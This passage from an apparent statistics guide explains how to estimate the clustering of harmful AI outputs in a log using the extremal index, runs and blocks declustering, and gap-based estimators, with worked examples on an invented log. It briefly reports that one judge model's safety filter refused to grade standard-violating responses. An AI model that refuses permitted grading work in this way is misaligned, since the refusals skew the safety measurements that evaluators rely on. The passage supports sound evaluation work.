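Some responses may have no score, perhaps because the grader crashed or refused, and these scores may not be missing at random. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark that compared language models as judges, the safety filter of one judge, Fanar, disproportionately blocked it from judging responses that violated the standard. Deleting unscored responses would also shorten the gaps. If the grader had failed on 38 of the 39 responses inside the invented log's gap of 40, deleting them would reduce the gap to 2.

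Packages deal with missing scores differently. The estimator that Gilleland documents in *Extemal Index* stops with an error by default, while exdex cuts the sequence at each missing value and treats the pieces as separate. evgam's *Estimate extremal index using 'intervals' method* (2025) lets the analyst supply the original positions, which keeps the gaps at their true length. Filling in the missing scores is riskier. Ferreira, Martins and Temido (2019), in *Extremal behaviour of a periodically controlled sequence with imputed values*, replaced missing values with the largest of the preceding observations, going back to the last one sure to be on record. They showed that the filled-in sequence has an extremal index of its own, related to that of the original. (Deliberately grading only a sample of the log raises further problems, which a later section covers.)

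If the logging system wrote the same response twice, the analyst should delete the copy because it contains no new information. But when an app automatically resends a request, perhaps after a time-out, the model's second response is a real output, even if the user saw only one of the two. It belongs next to the original in the same conversation, so that two failures on the same request count as one episode.

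Duplicate responses distort episode counts less than counts of flagged outputs. If every response in the invented log appeared twice, n would rise to 200,000 and N to 40, but there would still be six episodes. θ would halve to 0.15, so the effective number of draws, nθ, would stay at 30,000. Retries that follow only failures are a bigger problem. If a filter blocks each harmful response and triggers up to three retries, a single request can add four flagged outputs to the log, raising the flag rate even though the user saw none of them.

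### Why a graded score is better than a flag

Many safety evaluations record only whether a response is harmful, but graded scales are available. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) rates the likelihood and the severity of harm separately, each from 1 to 7. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) combines severity and likelihood into four levels. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had people label 1,250 responses from two GPT models as safe, low, medium or high in severity. A yes/no flag would put the 141 responses that were not safe in the same category, although 95 were low in severity and only seven were high.

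The definition of the extremal index also needs a threshold that rises as the log grows, which a flag cannot provide. If a harmful response scores 1 and any other response scores 0, a threshold of 0 flags every harmful response, so the expected number of flagged outputs keeps growing with the log instead of settling at a fixed value. A threshold of 1 flags nothing. Buriticá and colleagues' theorem connecting θ to the mean episode size excludes this case because it requires the highest possible score to have probability zero. A seven-point scale fails the same requirement. Lebedev cites a version of the definition that covers some whole-number scores, such as those with a geometric distribution, which has no highest value, unlike a flag or a seven-point scale.

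What a log can supply is O'Brien's probability that a flagged output is the last of its episode, with a fixed threshold u and a fixed distance r:

θ(u, r) = P(the next r responses all score at or below u | this one scores above u)

Lugrin, Davison and Tawn (2015), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Management in Temporal Dependence of Extremes*, attribute this threshold-based extremal index to Ledford and Tawn. The inverse of the index is the mean episode size when r consecutive unflagged responses end an episode. In the invented log, seven of the 20 flagged responses are followed by at least five unflagged ones in a row, so θ(u, 5) = 7/20 = 0.35. With r = 40, the gap of 40 no longer ends an episode, so θ(u, 40) = 6/20 = 0.30. The next section covers how to choose r.

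For some purposes θ(u, r) is more useful than the limit. Lugrin and colleagues studied winter flows on the River Ray in England from 1962 to 2008. In one model fitted to these data, θ(u, 4) tends to 1 as the threshold rises. As in the earlier example with normal noise, the limit doesn't show the clustering at lower levels. But a value of θ(u, r) at one level may not hold at another. Lugrin and colleagues point out that many estimates assume the value is constant above the chosen threshold, which is generally wrong in practice. Long episodes of mildly harmful responses therefore don't imply long episodes of very dangerous ones.

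Only the ranking of responses affects which ones are flagged, so the units of the score do not matter. Replacing the scores 1 to 7 with 1, 10, 100 and so on would leave every episode unchanged, provided that the threshold was converted too. If the score combines two scales, however, the ranking can depend on how they are combined. Suppose one piece of health advice has likelihood 2 and severity 7, and another has likelihood 4 and severity 4. Multiplying the two ratings ranks the second higher, by 16 to 14, but taking the larger rating ranks the first higher, by 7 to 4. The analyst should choose the rule for combining the scales before looking at the episodes.

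### Choosing the threshold

If the threshold is too low, flagged outputs are so common that unrelated ones fall close together by chance. For independent responses with flag rate p, the probability that the next r are all unflagged is (1 − p)^r, so θ(u, r) is below 1 even without any clustering. The severity labels from Hu and colleagues show how large this effect can be. (The prompts came from annotators who wrote them to cover every level of harm, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary traffic.)

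| Responses flagged | Number out of 1,250 | Flag rate p | θ(u, 5) if responses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium and high | 141 | 11.3% | 0.55 |
| Medium and high | 46 | 3.7% | 0.83 |
| High only | 7 | 0.56% | 0.97 |

An analyst using the lowest threshold could mistake chance for strong clustering. Chance has little effect at the highest threshold, but the seven outputs flagged there are too few for a useful estimate.

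The invented log is closer to the second problem. Its flag rate of 0.0002 gives a baseline of 0.9998^5, or 0.999, so there is no need to raise the threshold to avoid chance groupings. If an analyst raised it anyway, the log might keep four flagged outputs from the first episode, three from the fourth, one from the sixth and two of the three isolated outputs. With ten flagged outputs in five episodes, θ would rise from 0.30 to 0.50. This might mean that the worst failures cluster less, but one episode more or fewer would change the new estimate by 0.1.

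Lowering the threshold flags more outputs but also changes what counts as a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that in safety tests a stricter judge that flags borderline responses gives a higher harm rate for the same model. It is therefore sensible to start by choosing the threshold according to what the scores mean. On the health-advice severity scale, for instance, 6 stands for major life-altering harm, such as hospitalisation, so a threshold of 5 would flag scores of 6 and above.

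The usual check is to repeat the estimate at several thresholds and look for a range where it stays roughly constant. *The Extremal Index and the Maximum of a Dependent Stationary Pulse Load* (2015) does this with about 11 days of strain measurements, plotting the estimates against run length for each threshold. The estimates fell as the run length grew and appeared to approach a limit as the threshold rose. The final estimate, with a run length of 2, was 0.93. Süveges and Davison (2010), in *Model Misspecification in Peaks Over Threshold Analysis*, offer a more formal test of whether a model of the gaps fits the data for each combination of threshold and run length. The exdex package can run this test over a grid of combinations.

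The estimates may not be stable over any range of thresholds. *Bias correction for estimators of the extremal index* (2011) describes such data, for which any particular threshold is hard to justify. A seven-point scale has at most six usable thresholds, and the highest may have hardly any flagged outputs above them, so a stable range might contain only two or three thresholds. If the estimates keep changing with the threshold, the analyst should report θ(u, r) separately for each severity level that matters.

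A change of grader partway through the log can shift all the scores, so the later part may need a new threshold. The functions in evd (Stephenson's package) and extRemes accept a threshold that varies along the sequence. The analyst can set the new threshold by scoring the same responses with both graders. Choosing it to keep the flag rate constant would hide any real deterioration in the model.

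### Grader errors

When failures are rare, even an accurate grader can produce many false alarms. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe Pinterest's system for measuring how often people see content that breaks its rules. They calculate that if 0.1% of content violates a policy and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flags are false.

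For the invented log, a false-positive rate of 0.01% would add ten false alarms. If they fell at random, each would almost certainly stand alone and be counted as a new episode. The log would then have 16 episodes in 30 flagged outputs, and θ would rise from 0.30 to 0.53. An analyst would count nearly three times as many independent failures as there were and conclude that failures clustered much less than they did.

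False alarms can also cluster. Hu and colleagues compared GPT-5's severity grades with human labels on 5,000 decisions about responses, across four categories of harm. GPT-5 raised 233 false alarms and missed 76 harmful cases, and only 23% of its flags were correct. Nearly half of all its errors involved educational or explanatory text, and most of the others were reactions to particular words. A long conversation about a crime novel could cause such a grader to raise false alarms repeatedly. If all ten false alarms in the invented log came from one such conversation, the log would have seven episodes in 30 flagged outputs, and θ would fall to 0.23.

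A standard formula corrects the flag rate. Dobi and colleagues give it as

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

where recall is the share of real violations that the grader finds. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a similar correction, with error rates estimated from a set of responses that people have labelled. If the grader finds every failure in the invented log and adds ten false alarms, the formula gives (0.0003 − 0.0001)/(1 − 0.0001), or 0.0002, which is the original flag rate.

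But the formula does not identify which flags are false, so it cannot correct the episodes. If false alarms always stand alone, the analyst can subtract the expected ten from both the 16 episodes and the 30 flagged outputs and get (16 − 10)/(30 − 10) = 0.30. However, the actual number of false alarms could easily be seven or 13, which would put the true number of episodes at nine or three. With only 30 flagged outputs, it is better for a person to read them all, starting with the 13 that stand alone, because each of those counts as a whole episode.

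Missed failures can raise or lower the episode count. With a run length of 40, missing the flagged output at 65,014 would lengthen a gap from 40 to 41 and split the fourth episode, giving seven episodes in 19 flagged outputs (θ = 0.37). Missing the one at 26,010 would remove an episode, giving five in 19 (θ = 0.26).

When a grader misses many failures, the episodes it misses entirely will mostly be small. GPT-5 found 48% of the harmful cases in Hu and colleagues' test. If a grader with that recall missed failures at random, it would find at least one output from the episode of eight 99.5% of the time, but each single failure only 48% of the time. Even if no episode split, it would flag an average of about 9.6 outputs in 4.3 episodes, so θ would be around 0.45.

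Graders differ in which kind of error they make more often. In *UDHRBench*, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the opposite. On graded scales, many errors are small. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5's ratings, on a four-level scale from none to severe, matched a person's exactly in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. Small errors matter most in conversations whose severity stays close to the threshold, where they can leave gaps in an episode by moving some scores below it.

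Reading the unflagged responses around each flagged output will find many of these holes, but not isolated failures that the grader missed. If there were three of those among 100,000 responses, a random check of 1,000 would have about a 3% chance of finding any.

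## Grouping flagged outputs by run length or block

Two standard methods group flagged outputs into episodes. Runs declustering starts a new episode at the first flagged output after a long enough stretch of unflagged ones. The blocks method cuts the log into blocks of equal length and counts each block that contains a flagged output as one episode. Both estimate the extremal index θ by dividing the number of episodes by the number of flagged outputs. The analyst must choose the minimum stretch for the runs method and the block length for the blocks method.

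### Runs declustering

The procedure is simple enough to do by hand:

1. Choose a threshold u and a run length r.
2. Start the first episode at the first flagged output.
3. Go to the next flagged output. If the gap is greater than r, start a new episode. Otherwise, add the output to the current one.
4. Repeat step 3 until no flagged outputs remain, then count the episodes, C. The estimate of θ is C/N.

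The episode count therefore depends only on how many gaps are longer than r:

C = 1 + (number of gaps greater than r)

The 19 gaps in the invented log, sorted by size, are nine 1s, three 2s, a 3, a 40, and then 9,000, 12,000, 14,000, 21,000 and 30,000.

| Run length r | Gaps greater than r | Episodes C | Estimate of θ | Mean episode size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
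| 3 to 39 | 6 | 7 | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| 40 to 8,999 | 5 | 6 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 9,000 to 11,999 | 4 | 5 | 0.25 | 4.0 |

The count keeps falling as r grows, until a run length of 30,000 puts all 20 flagged outputs into one episode.

Authors define the run length differently. Robert puts two exceedances in the same cluster if fewer than r ordinary values separate them, which matches the rule above. *Analysis of estimation methods for the extremal index* (Ferreira, 2018) ends a cluster after only s − 1 ordinary values, where s is the run parameter. Setting the parameter to 2 therefore gives eight episodes in the invented log under Robert's definition and 11 under Ferreira's. Software defaults also need checking, because the function Gilleland documents uses a run length of 1 unless the user changes it, which also gives 11 episodes.

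The usual formula for the runs estimator counts flagged outputs that have r unflagged responses after them, so it misses an episode that ends fewer than r responses before the end of the data. In the invented log, 8,942 responses follow the last flagged output, so this happens only if r is greater than 8,942. The problem is more serious when each conversation is a separate sequence. *Statistical inference on D^(d)(u_n) condition and estimation of the Extremal Index* (2019) applies the formula to summer temperatures at two weather stations and treats each year separately. A hot day at the end of August can't count as the last of its cluster, but that loses little in a summer of 92 days. In a conversation of ten responses with r = 5, the formula would miss every episode that ended in the second half. The step-by-step procedure avoids this because it counts an episode when it starts.

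### Reading the plateau

A common way to choose r is to plot the estimate of θ against r and look for a plateau, a range of run lengths over which the estimate stays the same. With runs declustering, a plateau is a range that contains no observed gap lengths. If failures come in tight groups that are far apart, the gaps within episodes are much shorter than the gaps between them, and the estimate is flat between the short gaps and the long ones.

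The plot should use a logarithmic scale for r. On a linear scale, the plateau from 3 to 39 would be too narrow to see, while the range from 14,000 to 20,999, where the estimate is 0.15, would look like a substantial plateau. On a logarithmic scale, the widest plateau before the episodes start to merge runs from 40 to 8,999, a factor of 225, compared with a factor of 13 for the plateau from 3 to 39. The estimate also stays at 0.05 for every run length from 30,000 up, but this gives no information about clustering.

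Episodes in real logs will rarely be this clearly separated. If six episodes start at random among 100,000 responses, the shortest of the five gaps between them averages about 2,900 positions, and the chance that all five are at least 9,000 is only about 3%. In a log with more episodes, some gaps between unrelated episodes would be as short as the gaps within episodes, and there might be no plateau.

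### The gap of 40

Hardly anyone would group outputs across the five longest gaps in the invented log without other evidence of a common cause. Hardly anyone would split outputs at gaps of 1, 2 or 3 either. Only the gap of 40, within the fourth episode, requires real judgement. Deciding whether to split the episode there takes more information than the outputs' positions, and the transcripts might provide it.

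The analyst should start with the conversation and user IDs. If positions 65,014 and 65,054 belong to different users who sent unrelated prompts, there are two episodes. If they belong to the same conversation, the analyst should next check the scores of the 39 responses in between. Scores just below the threshold suggest that the conversation never recovered, which favours one episode. Scores at the bottom of the scale suggest that it did recover, although the user may then have returned to the earlier subject. A prompt that refers to the first four failures, or a response that reuses their wording, would be evidence of such a return.

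To test whether the earlier failures contributed to the later ones, the analyst could regenerate the response at 65,054 a few hundred times with the original history, then again with the four earlier failures rewritten as safe replies. If the failure rate fell from, say, 30% to 1%, the earlier failures were a major cause and the six outputs belong together. If it stayed at 30%, the later prompt was probably enough to cause the failure, though the six outputs could still share a cause if that prompt was a copy of the one that led to the first failure.

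Splitting the episode changes θ only from 0.30 to 0.35, a smaller difference than the uncertainty from having so few episodes. A later section covers how the episode count affects the error bars.

### The blocks method

To use the blocks estimator, the analyst cuts the log into k blocks of b responses each and counts every block with at least one flagged output as one episode. This method needs no rule about gaps. With blocks of 10,000 responses, six of the ten blocks in the invented log contain a flagged output. The estimate of the extremal index is the number of episodes divided by the number of flagged outputs, or 6/20 = 0.30.

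With blocks of 1,000, the estimate is 7/20 = 0.35. The extra episode comes from a boundary between positions 5,000 and 5,001, which separates the first flagged output from the other seven in its group. The gap of 40 does not add an episode, because positions 65,014 and 65,054 are in the same block. So this estimate agrees with the runs estimate for r = 3 to 39 only by coincidence.

Long blocks have the opposite problem: two or more episodes can fall in the same block and count as one. If episodes start at random and a block has τ flagged outputs on average, the share of blocks with at least one is about 1 − e^(−θτ). The simple estimator then tends towards

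(1 − e^(−θτ)) / τ

which is always less than θ. With θ = 0.3 and τ = 2, it is 0.23. The invented log gives 0.30 with blocks of 10,000 only because no two of its episodes share a block.

A logarithmic version corrects for this. Ferreira attributes it to Smith and Weissman and gives it as

θ = log(1 − C/k) / (b · log(1 − N/n))

where C is the number of blocks with a flagged output. The numerator is the logarithm of the share of clean blocks. The denominator is the logarithm of the share that would be clean if responses were independent with the same flag rate. The formula is therefore the definition of θ with observed shares in place of probabilities. For blocks of 10,000 it gives log(0.4)/(10,000 · log(0.9998)) = 0.46, and for blocks of 1,000 it gives log(0.93)/(1,000 · log(0.9998)) = 0.36.

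An estimate of 0.46 implies about nine episodes. This is more than the six blocks with flagged outputs because the formula corrects for blocks that probably contain more than one episode. Judging by the positions of the flagged outputs, none of the six does, unless the gap of 40 counts as a break. Ten blocks are too few for this correction to be reliable. With five clean blocks instead of four, the estimate would be 0.35, and with three it would be 0.60. With no clean blocks, it would be undefined, because the formula would require the logarithm of zero.

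The logarithmic estimate also tends to be too high in small samples. Robert, Segers and Ferro (2008), in *A Sliding Blocks Estimator for the Extremal Index*, derive an approximation for this bias and propose subtracting it. For ten blocks with θ = 0.3 and the episode sizes of the invented log, the approximate bias is about 0.05, which explains only part of the difference between 0.46 and 0.30.

### Sliding blocks

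The boundary at position 5,000 happened to split the first episode. That episode spans 11 positions, so blocks of 1,000 starting at a random point in the log would have split it only about 1% of the time. Sliding blocks remove this dependence on the starting point by using every possible one. A window of b responses moves through the log one position at a time, giving n − b + 1 overlapping blocks.

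A window of 1,000 outputs has 99,001 possible positions in the invented log. Each of the three isolated flagged outputs lies in 1,000 windows. The first episode touches 1,010 windows, the fourth 1,045 and the sixth 1,003. No window touches two episodes, so 6,058 windows contain a flagged output. Dividing by the window length gives 6.06 episodes, close to the six counted by eye, and dividing that by the 20 flagged outputs gives θ = 0.30. The logarithmic version uses the share of clean windows, 92,943/99,001 = 0.9388, and the average number of flagged outputs per window, 0.2. Its estimate is θ = −log(0.9388)/0.2 = 0.32.

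| Block length | Blocks with a flagged output | Simple estimate | Logarithmic estimate | Logarithmic estimate, sliding blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 of 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 7 of 100 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 20,000 | 4 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Overlapping windows share most of their data, so it is surprising that they add any precision. Robert and colleagues proved that they do for the logarithmic estimator. Let α = θτ be the average number of episodes per block, and let c² be the variance of the episode sizes divided by the square of their mean. For large samples, the variances of the two estimates are approximately

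disjoint blocks: (θ²/k) · [(e^α − 1 − α)/α² + c²/α]

sliding blocks: (θ²/k) · [2(e^α − 1 − α − α²/2)/α³ + c²/α]

The expression for sliding blocks is never larger. In the invented log, c² is 0.68. With θ = 0.3 and blocks of 10,000, α is 0.6, and sliding reduces the standard error from 0.126 to 0.117. With blocks of 1,000, α is 0.06, and sliding reduces it only from 0.103 to 0.102. When episodes are rare relative to the block length, nearly all the uncertainty comes from variation in episode size (the c² term), which sliding does not reduce.

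In *Asymptotics for sliding blocks estimators of rare events*, Drees and Neblung (2020) proved that sliding blocks are never less precise than disjoint ones in large samples when the threshold is so high that most blocks contain no exceedance. They also proved that the disjoint blocks, sliding blocks and runs estimators of θ all have the same limiting distribution in this setting. According to *Asymptotic expansions for blocks estimators* (2023), sliding blocks are strictly more precise when the analyst uses the highest value in each block instead of exceedances of a high threshold. For a log of rare failures, the main benefit of sliding is therefore that the estimate no longer depends on where the blocks start.

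Each conversation in a log is a natural block. Counting the conversations with at least one flagged output never splits an episode that falls within one conversation. This gives the same count as runs declustering applied to each conversation separately, with a run length longer than any conversation. Because conversations differ in length, the standard formulas for blocks do not apply directly, but the count needs no correction unless many conversations contain several unrelated failures.

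### Choosing the run length from subject knowledge

If r is too short, a few harmless responses will split an episode, making C and θ too high. If r is too long, unrelated episodes will merge, making both too low. A rough model helps find a range where both errors are rare.

In the extended two-state model, with the values chosen earlier to fit the invented log, the probability that a gap within an episode exceeds r is 0.273^r, which is 27% for r = 1, 7% for r = 2 and 0.2% for r = 5. The probability that an unrelated episode starts within r responses and is merged with the previous one is 1 − e^(−0.00006r), from the calculation in the previous section. This is 0.6% for r = 100 and 6% for r = 1,000, so any run length between about 5 and 100 should work well. If episodes were 100 times as frequent, the chance of merging at r = 100 would be 45%, and the safe range would be much narrower.

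The model assumes that harmful stretches have no long quiet periods, which may not hold in real conversations. *Statistical Inference for Extremes of Stationary Processes*, a set of lecture notes, recommends setting the run length r to the distance at which extremes become independent. For chatbots, the available evidence gives only a lower limit. In the mental-health audit described earlier, the effect of one bad reply did not clearly fade over the next five turns, so r should be at least 5. The length of a typical conversation is a sensible upper limit if most of the dependence ends with the conversation.

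Fixing the run length r in advance prevents a developer from choosing a longer one after seeing the log to report fewer independent failures. It also allows fair comparisons between two models, or between two months of traffic. *A lightweight framework for characterising extreme precipitation events in climate ensembles* uses a fixed run length of 3 for every simulated climate series. But subject knowledge seldom leads to one number, and an example in Gilleland's documentation uses 9 for rainfall.

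### Choosing it from the data

The alternative is to choose r from the gaps or the estimates. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) first estimates θ with sliding blocks and then requires gaps of at least 1/θ between the values it keeps. It reports that for climate data, the values left after such declustering often have an extremal index close to 1, as expected if the clustering has been removed. In the invented log, θ is 0.3 and 1/θ is about 3.3, so a run length of 4 would give seven episodes.

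This rule is weak because 1/θ measures the average number of flagged outputs in an episode, not how long the episode lasts. If each harmful conversation produced three flagged outputs, ten responses apart, 1/θ would be 3, but grouping them as one episode would require a run length r of at least 10. Checking whether θ is near 1 for the values left after declustering can show that r is too short, but not that it is too long, because merging unrelated episodes also leaves values that are far apart.

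Other methods automate the search for a plateau. *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes* (2025) estimates θ for many block lengths, finds a range where log(1/θ) is stable and pools the estimates from that range. *Statistical inference on D^(d)(u_n) condition and estimation of the Extremal Index* chooses a run length by testing how many ordinary values in a row it takes to make another exceedance soon afterwards unlikely.

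Ferreira tested an automatic method by Fukutome, Liniger and Süveges that chooses the threshold and run length together. It discards every combination that fails the Süveges and Davison test from the previous section, then selects the remaining combination that leaves the most clusters. In Ferreira's trials, the test needed more than 80 exceedances to work well, four times as many as the invented log contains.

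Most logs of serious failures will also be too small for that. A reasonable approach is to fix r from what is known about conversations, then report how C changes at half and double that value. With r = 10, the invented log gives seven episodes, and r = 5 and r = 20 give seven as well. An analyst who reports that result should add that the count drops to six at r = 40. (Estimators based on the distribution of gaps, which the next section covers, can do without a run length.)

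### What simulations show

In a simulation the true θ is known, so researchers can measure the error of each estimate. Ferreira generated 1,000 sequences of 1,000 values from each of six processes, chose the run length automatically and applied the runs estimator at three thresholds. The results for four of the processes show how quickly the typical error (the root mean squared error) grows as exceedances become scarcer.

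| Process | True θ | About 50 exceedances | About 25 | About 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving maxima | 0.50 | 0.055 | 0.063 | 0.095 |
| Max-autoregressive | 0.50 | 0.071 | 0.095 | 0.155 |
| Markov chain with extreme-value dependence | 0.33 | 0.089 | 0.134 | 0.212 |
| GARCH, a model of volatile financial returns | 0.45 | 0.155 | 0.187 | 0.257 |

The invented log has 20 flagged outputs, which puts it between the last two columns, so an error of 0.1 to 0.2 would not be unusual. An error that size is several times the difference between counting six episodes and counting seven.

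No single block length was best for every process either. Ferreira tested an estimator by Northrop that uses only the highest value in each block, with blocks of 5 to 40 values. As the disjoint blocks grew, its error fell from 0.305 to 0.202 on the Markov chain but rose from 0.032 to 0.145 on another process. Blocks of 20 to 40 tended to work better, which Ferreira considers consistent with the common rule of using blocks of about √n values. For the invented log, that rule gives blocks of 316 values. No block boundary cuts an episode, and the simple estimate is 0.30.

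Robert and colleagues simulated sequences of 10,000 values and used blocks of 25 to 400. The logarithmic estimates tended to be too high. Their bias was smallest at intermediate block lengths, while their variance rose with block length. Sliding blocks always gave lower standard errors than disjoint blocks in the main set of simulations, but the advantage was less clear for a model of financial volatility.

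Simulations in *Estimation of cluster functionals for regularly varying time series* (Cissokho and Kulik, 2021) favoured blocks over runs for estimating θ, but they are not a reason to prefer blocks for a log of rare failures. The paper proved that the two kinds of estimator have the same variance in the limit, and blocks did better in the simulations mainly because the runs estimates were more biased. The simulations used sequences of 1,000 values, flagged the top 5% or 10%, and set the block or run length to 8 or 9. At those rates, the chance groupings described in the previous section distort both estimates. For independent data with 10% of values flagged, the correct answer is 1, but a run length of 8 gives about 0.9^8 = 0.43 and blocks of 8 give (1 − 0.9^8)/0.8 = 0.71. At the invented log's flag rate of 0.0002, both would give more than 0.99.

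The method for finding a plateau can matter as much as the estimator. In the study of heuristic tools, Ferreira varied the threshold and compared several algorithms that look for a stable range of estimates. For sequences of 100 values from a process with θ = 0.5, the runs estimator had a typical error of 0.13 with one algorithm and 0.32 with another. The less accurate algorithm tended to choose too low a threshold, where the estimates were stable but badly biased.

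Estimates from real data show the same sensitivity, though the true θ is unknown. For winter temperatures in Wooster, Ohio, from 1983 to 1988, Ferreira reports that Coles obtained θ = 0.42 with a run length of 2 and 0.27 with a run length of 4, at the same threshold. The average cold spell therefore contained 2.4 or 3.7 extreme days, depending on the run length. For daily falls in the FTSE 100 share index from 1968 to 2001, Robert and colleagues found that their sliding-blocks estimates settled near 1/3 as the block length changed, about half the value an earlier study had obtained with a different estimator. An estimate that is stable across block lengths may therefore still differ substantially from one obtained by another reasonable method.

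## Estimating the extremal index from the gaps

Runs and blocks declustering first group the flagged outputs and then compute the extremal index θ from the groups. In *Inference for clusters of extreme values*, Ferro and Segers (2003) instead estimate θ from the gaps between flagged outputs, without choosing a run length or block length, and then use the estimate to form the episodes.

### Short gaps and long gaps

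Take the gap T between one flagged output and the next, and multiply it by the flag rate q = N/n. Ferro and Segers proved that as the threshold rises,

P(qT > t) → θ e^(−θt) for every t > 0

The next flagged output is more than t/q responses away only if two conditions hold. The current one must be the last of its episode, which has probability θ, and no new episode can start during those t/q responses. Episodes start at a rate of θq per response, so the second condition has probability e^(−θt).

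With probability 1 − θ, the next flagged output belongs to the same episode. The gap between the two outputs then stays short as q tends to zero, so the scaled gap also tends to zero, as Auld and Papastathopoulos explain. In the limit, the scaled gaps therefore follow a mixture distribution, equal to zero with probability 1 − θ and exponential with mean 1/θ with probability θ. This result requires a slightly stronger condition on long-range dependence than the existence of θ does.

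θ is both the share of gaps that separate episodes and the inverse of the mean scaled length of those gaps. In the invented log, q is 0.0002. The 14 shortest gaps have scaled lengths between 0.0002 and 0.008, and the five longest have scaled lengths of 1.8, 2.4, 2.8, 4.2 and 6.0. The five long gaps are 5/19 = 0.26 of all gaps, and the inverse of their mean scaled length is 1/3.44 = 0.29. Both estimates are close to the 0.30 from counting six episodes.

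### The intervals estimator

An analyst who does not want to decide which gaps are long can use the first two moments of the mixture. The mean is θ · (1/θ) = 1, whatever θ is. An exponential variable with mean 1/θ has a mean square of 2/θ², so the mean square of the mixture is θ · 2/θ² = 2/θ. Dividing twice the squared mean by the mean square therefore gives θ. With sample averages in place of the moments, q cancels:

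θ = 2(ΣT)² / ((N − 1) ΣT²)

Ferro and Segers use this version only if no gap is longer than 2. Otherwise they use

θ = 2(Σ(T − 1))² / ((N − 1) Σ(T − 1)(T − 2))

The subtractions correct for real gaps being positive whole numbers. Suppose that a gap exceeds k with probability θp^k for k = 1, 2, 3, …, which is the whole-number counterpart of the mixture. Then T − 1 has mean θp/(1 − p), and (T − 1)(T − 2) has mean 2θp²/(1 − p)². Twice the square of the first mean, divided by the second, is exactly θ. If every gap is 1 or 2, the denominator is zero, so the simpler version is still needed then.

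Either ratio can exceed 1, so software caps the result at 1. Ferro and Coelho (2005) published a short R function that does this. For a log with fewer than two flagged outputs, the function returns 1 with a warning, and an analyst should treat that value as missing. The function also flags scores equal to the threshold, which makes a large difference on a seven-point scale.

In the invented log, Σ(T − 1) is 86,039 and Σ(T − 1)(T − 2) is 1,761,743,494, so

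θ = 2 · 86,039² / (19 · 1,761,743,494) = 0.44

That is well above 0.30, and the gap of 40 is not the reason. Changing it to 1 would alter the estimate by less than 0.001. Squaring the gaps leaves the five longest in control of the answer. If m gaps are long and the others are negligible, the formula is approximately

θ ≈ (2m/(N − 1)) / (1 + v)

where v is the variance of the long gaps divided by their squared mean. For a large number of exponential gaps, v is close to 1, and the estimate is close to m/(N − 1), the share of gaps that are long. Five exponential gaps have an average v of about 0.67, which would give an estimate of 0.32. The log's five long gaps happen to be unusually even, with v = 0.19, so the estimate is 0.526/1.19 = 0.44. If the gap of 30,000 had been 60,000, it would have been 0.32. Evenly spaced episodes are not evidence that there were more of them.

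### Automatic declustering

The estimate of θ implies a number of episodes, which Ferro and Segers use to choose the breaks. *Threshold selection for extremal index estimation* (2020) gives the reasoning: if a share θ of the gaps separate episodes, those should be the longest ones. The procedure has four steps:

1. Multiply θ by N, round down and add 1 to get a provisional number of episodes, C.
2. Sort the gaps from longest to shortest.
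3. If the gaps ranked C − 1 and C are equal, lower C by 1, and repeat until they differ.
4. Use the gap ranked C as the run length, so that the C − 1 longer gaps become the breaks.

For the invented log, 0.44 · 20 is 8.8, so C starts at 9. The eighth and ninth longest gaps are both 2, and a rule based on length can't separate them, so C falls to 8. The seventh longest gap is 3 and the eighth is 2, so the run length is 2 and the log has eight episodes.

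This splits the first group of eight flagged outputs at a gap of 3, which is hard to justify for a single conversation. With this procedure the analyst doesn't have to choose a run length, but any error in θ carries over to the episodes. Here the even spacing of the long gaps led to a split inside a tight group, thousands of positions away from most of those gaps. The same steps work with an estimate of θ from another method. With θ = 0.33 they give seven episodes and a run length of 3, and with θ = 0.27 they give six episodes and a run length of 40.

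### Gaps shortened by K

Süveges and Davison replace the moments with a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed gaps as a function of θ. They shorten each gap by a fixed number K, setting any that would be negative to zero:

S = max(T − K, 0)

K works like the run length r, because a gap of K or less becomes zero and counts as a gap within an episode. The shortened gaps have the same limiting mixture for any fixed K, because K responses are negligible compared with the distance between episodes.

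Let N0 be the number of zero values and N1 the number of nonzero ones. A zero has probability 1 − θ. A nonzero value has probability θ of occurring and then an exponential density of θe^(−θqS), so θ appears twice. If the shortened gaps are independent, the log-likelihood is

ℓ(θ) = N0 log(1 − θ) + 2 N1 log θ − θqΣS

At the maximum the derivative is zero:

−N0/(1 − θ) + 2N1/θ − A = 0, where A = qΣS

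Multiplying by θ(1 − θ) and rearranging gives a quadratic:

Aθ² − (A + N0 + 2N1)θ + 2N1 = 0

At θ = 0 the left side is 2N1, and at θ = 1 it is −N0. If there are gaps of both kinds, one root therefore lies between 0 and 1, and it is the smaller one:

θ = [A + N0 + 2N1 − √((A + N0 + 2N1)² − 8N1A)] / (2A)

With K = 3 in the invented log, N0 = 13, N1 = 6 and ΣS = 86,022, so A = 17.20 and the estimate is (42.20 − 30.91)/34.41 = 0.33. With K = 40, N0 = 14, N1 = 5 and A = 17.16, and the estimate falls to 0.27. The runs estimates for the same two values of K were 0.35 and 0.30.

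With K = 0, no observed gap would be zero, so every flagged output would count as a separate episode in the likelihood, and the estimated extremal index for the log would be 1. The method therefore has to shorten the gaps, even though this is unnecessary in the limiting theory.

The K-gaps estimate uses the sum of the long gaps, not their squares. Increasing the gap of 30,000 to 60,000 would lower the K-gaps estimate only from 0.33 to 0.32 at K = 3, while the intervals estimate would drop from 0.44 to 0.32.

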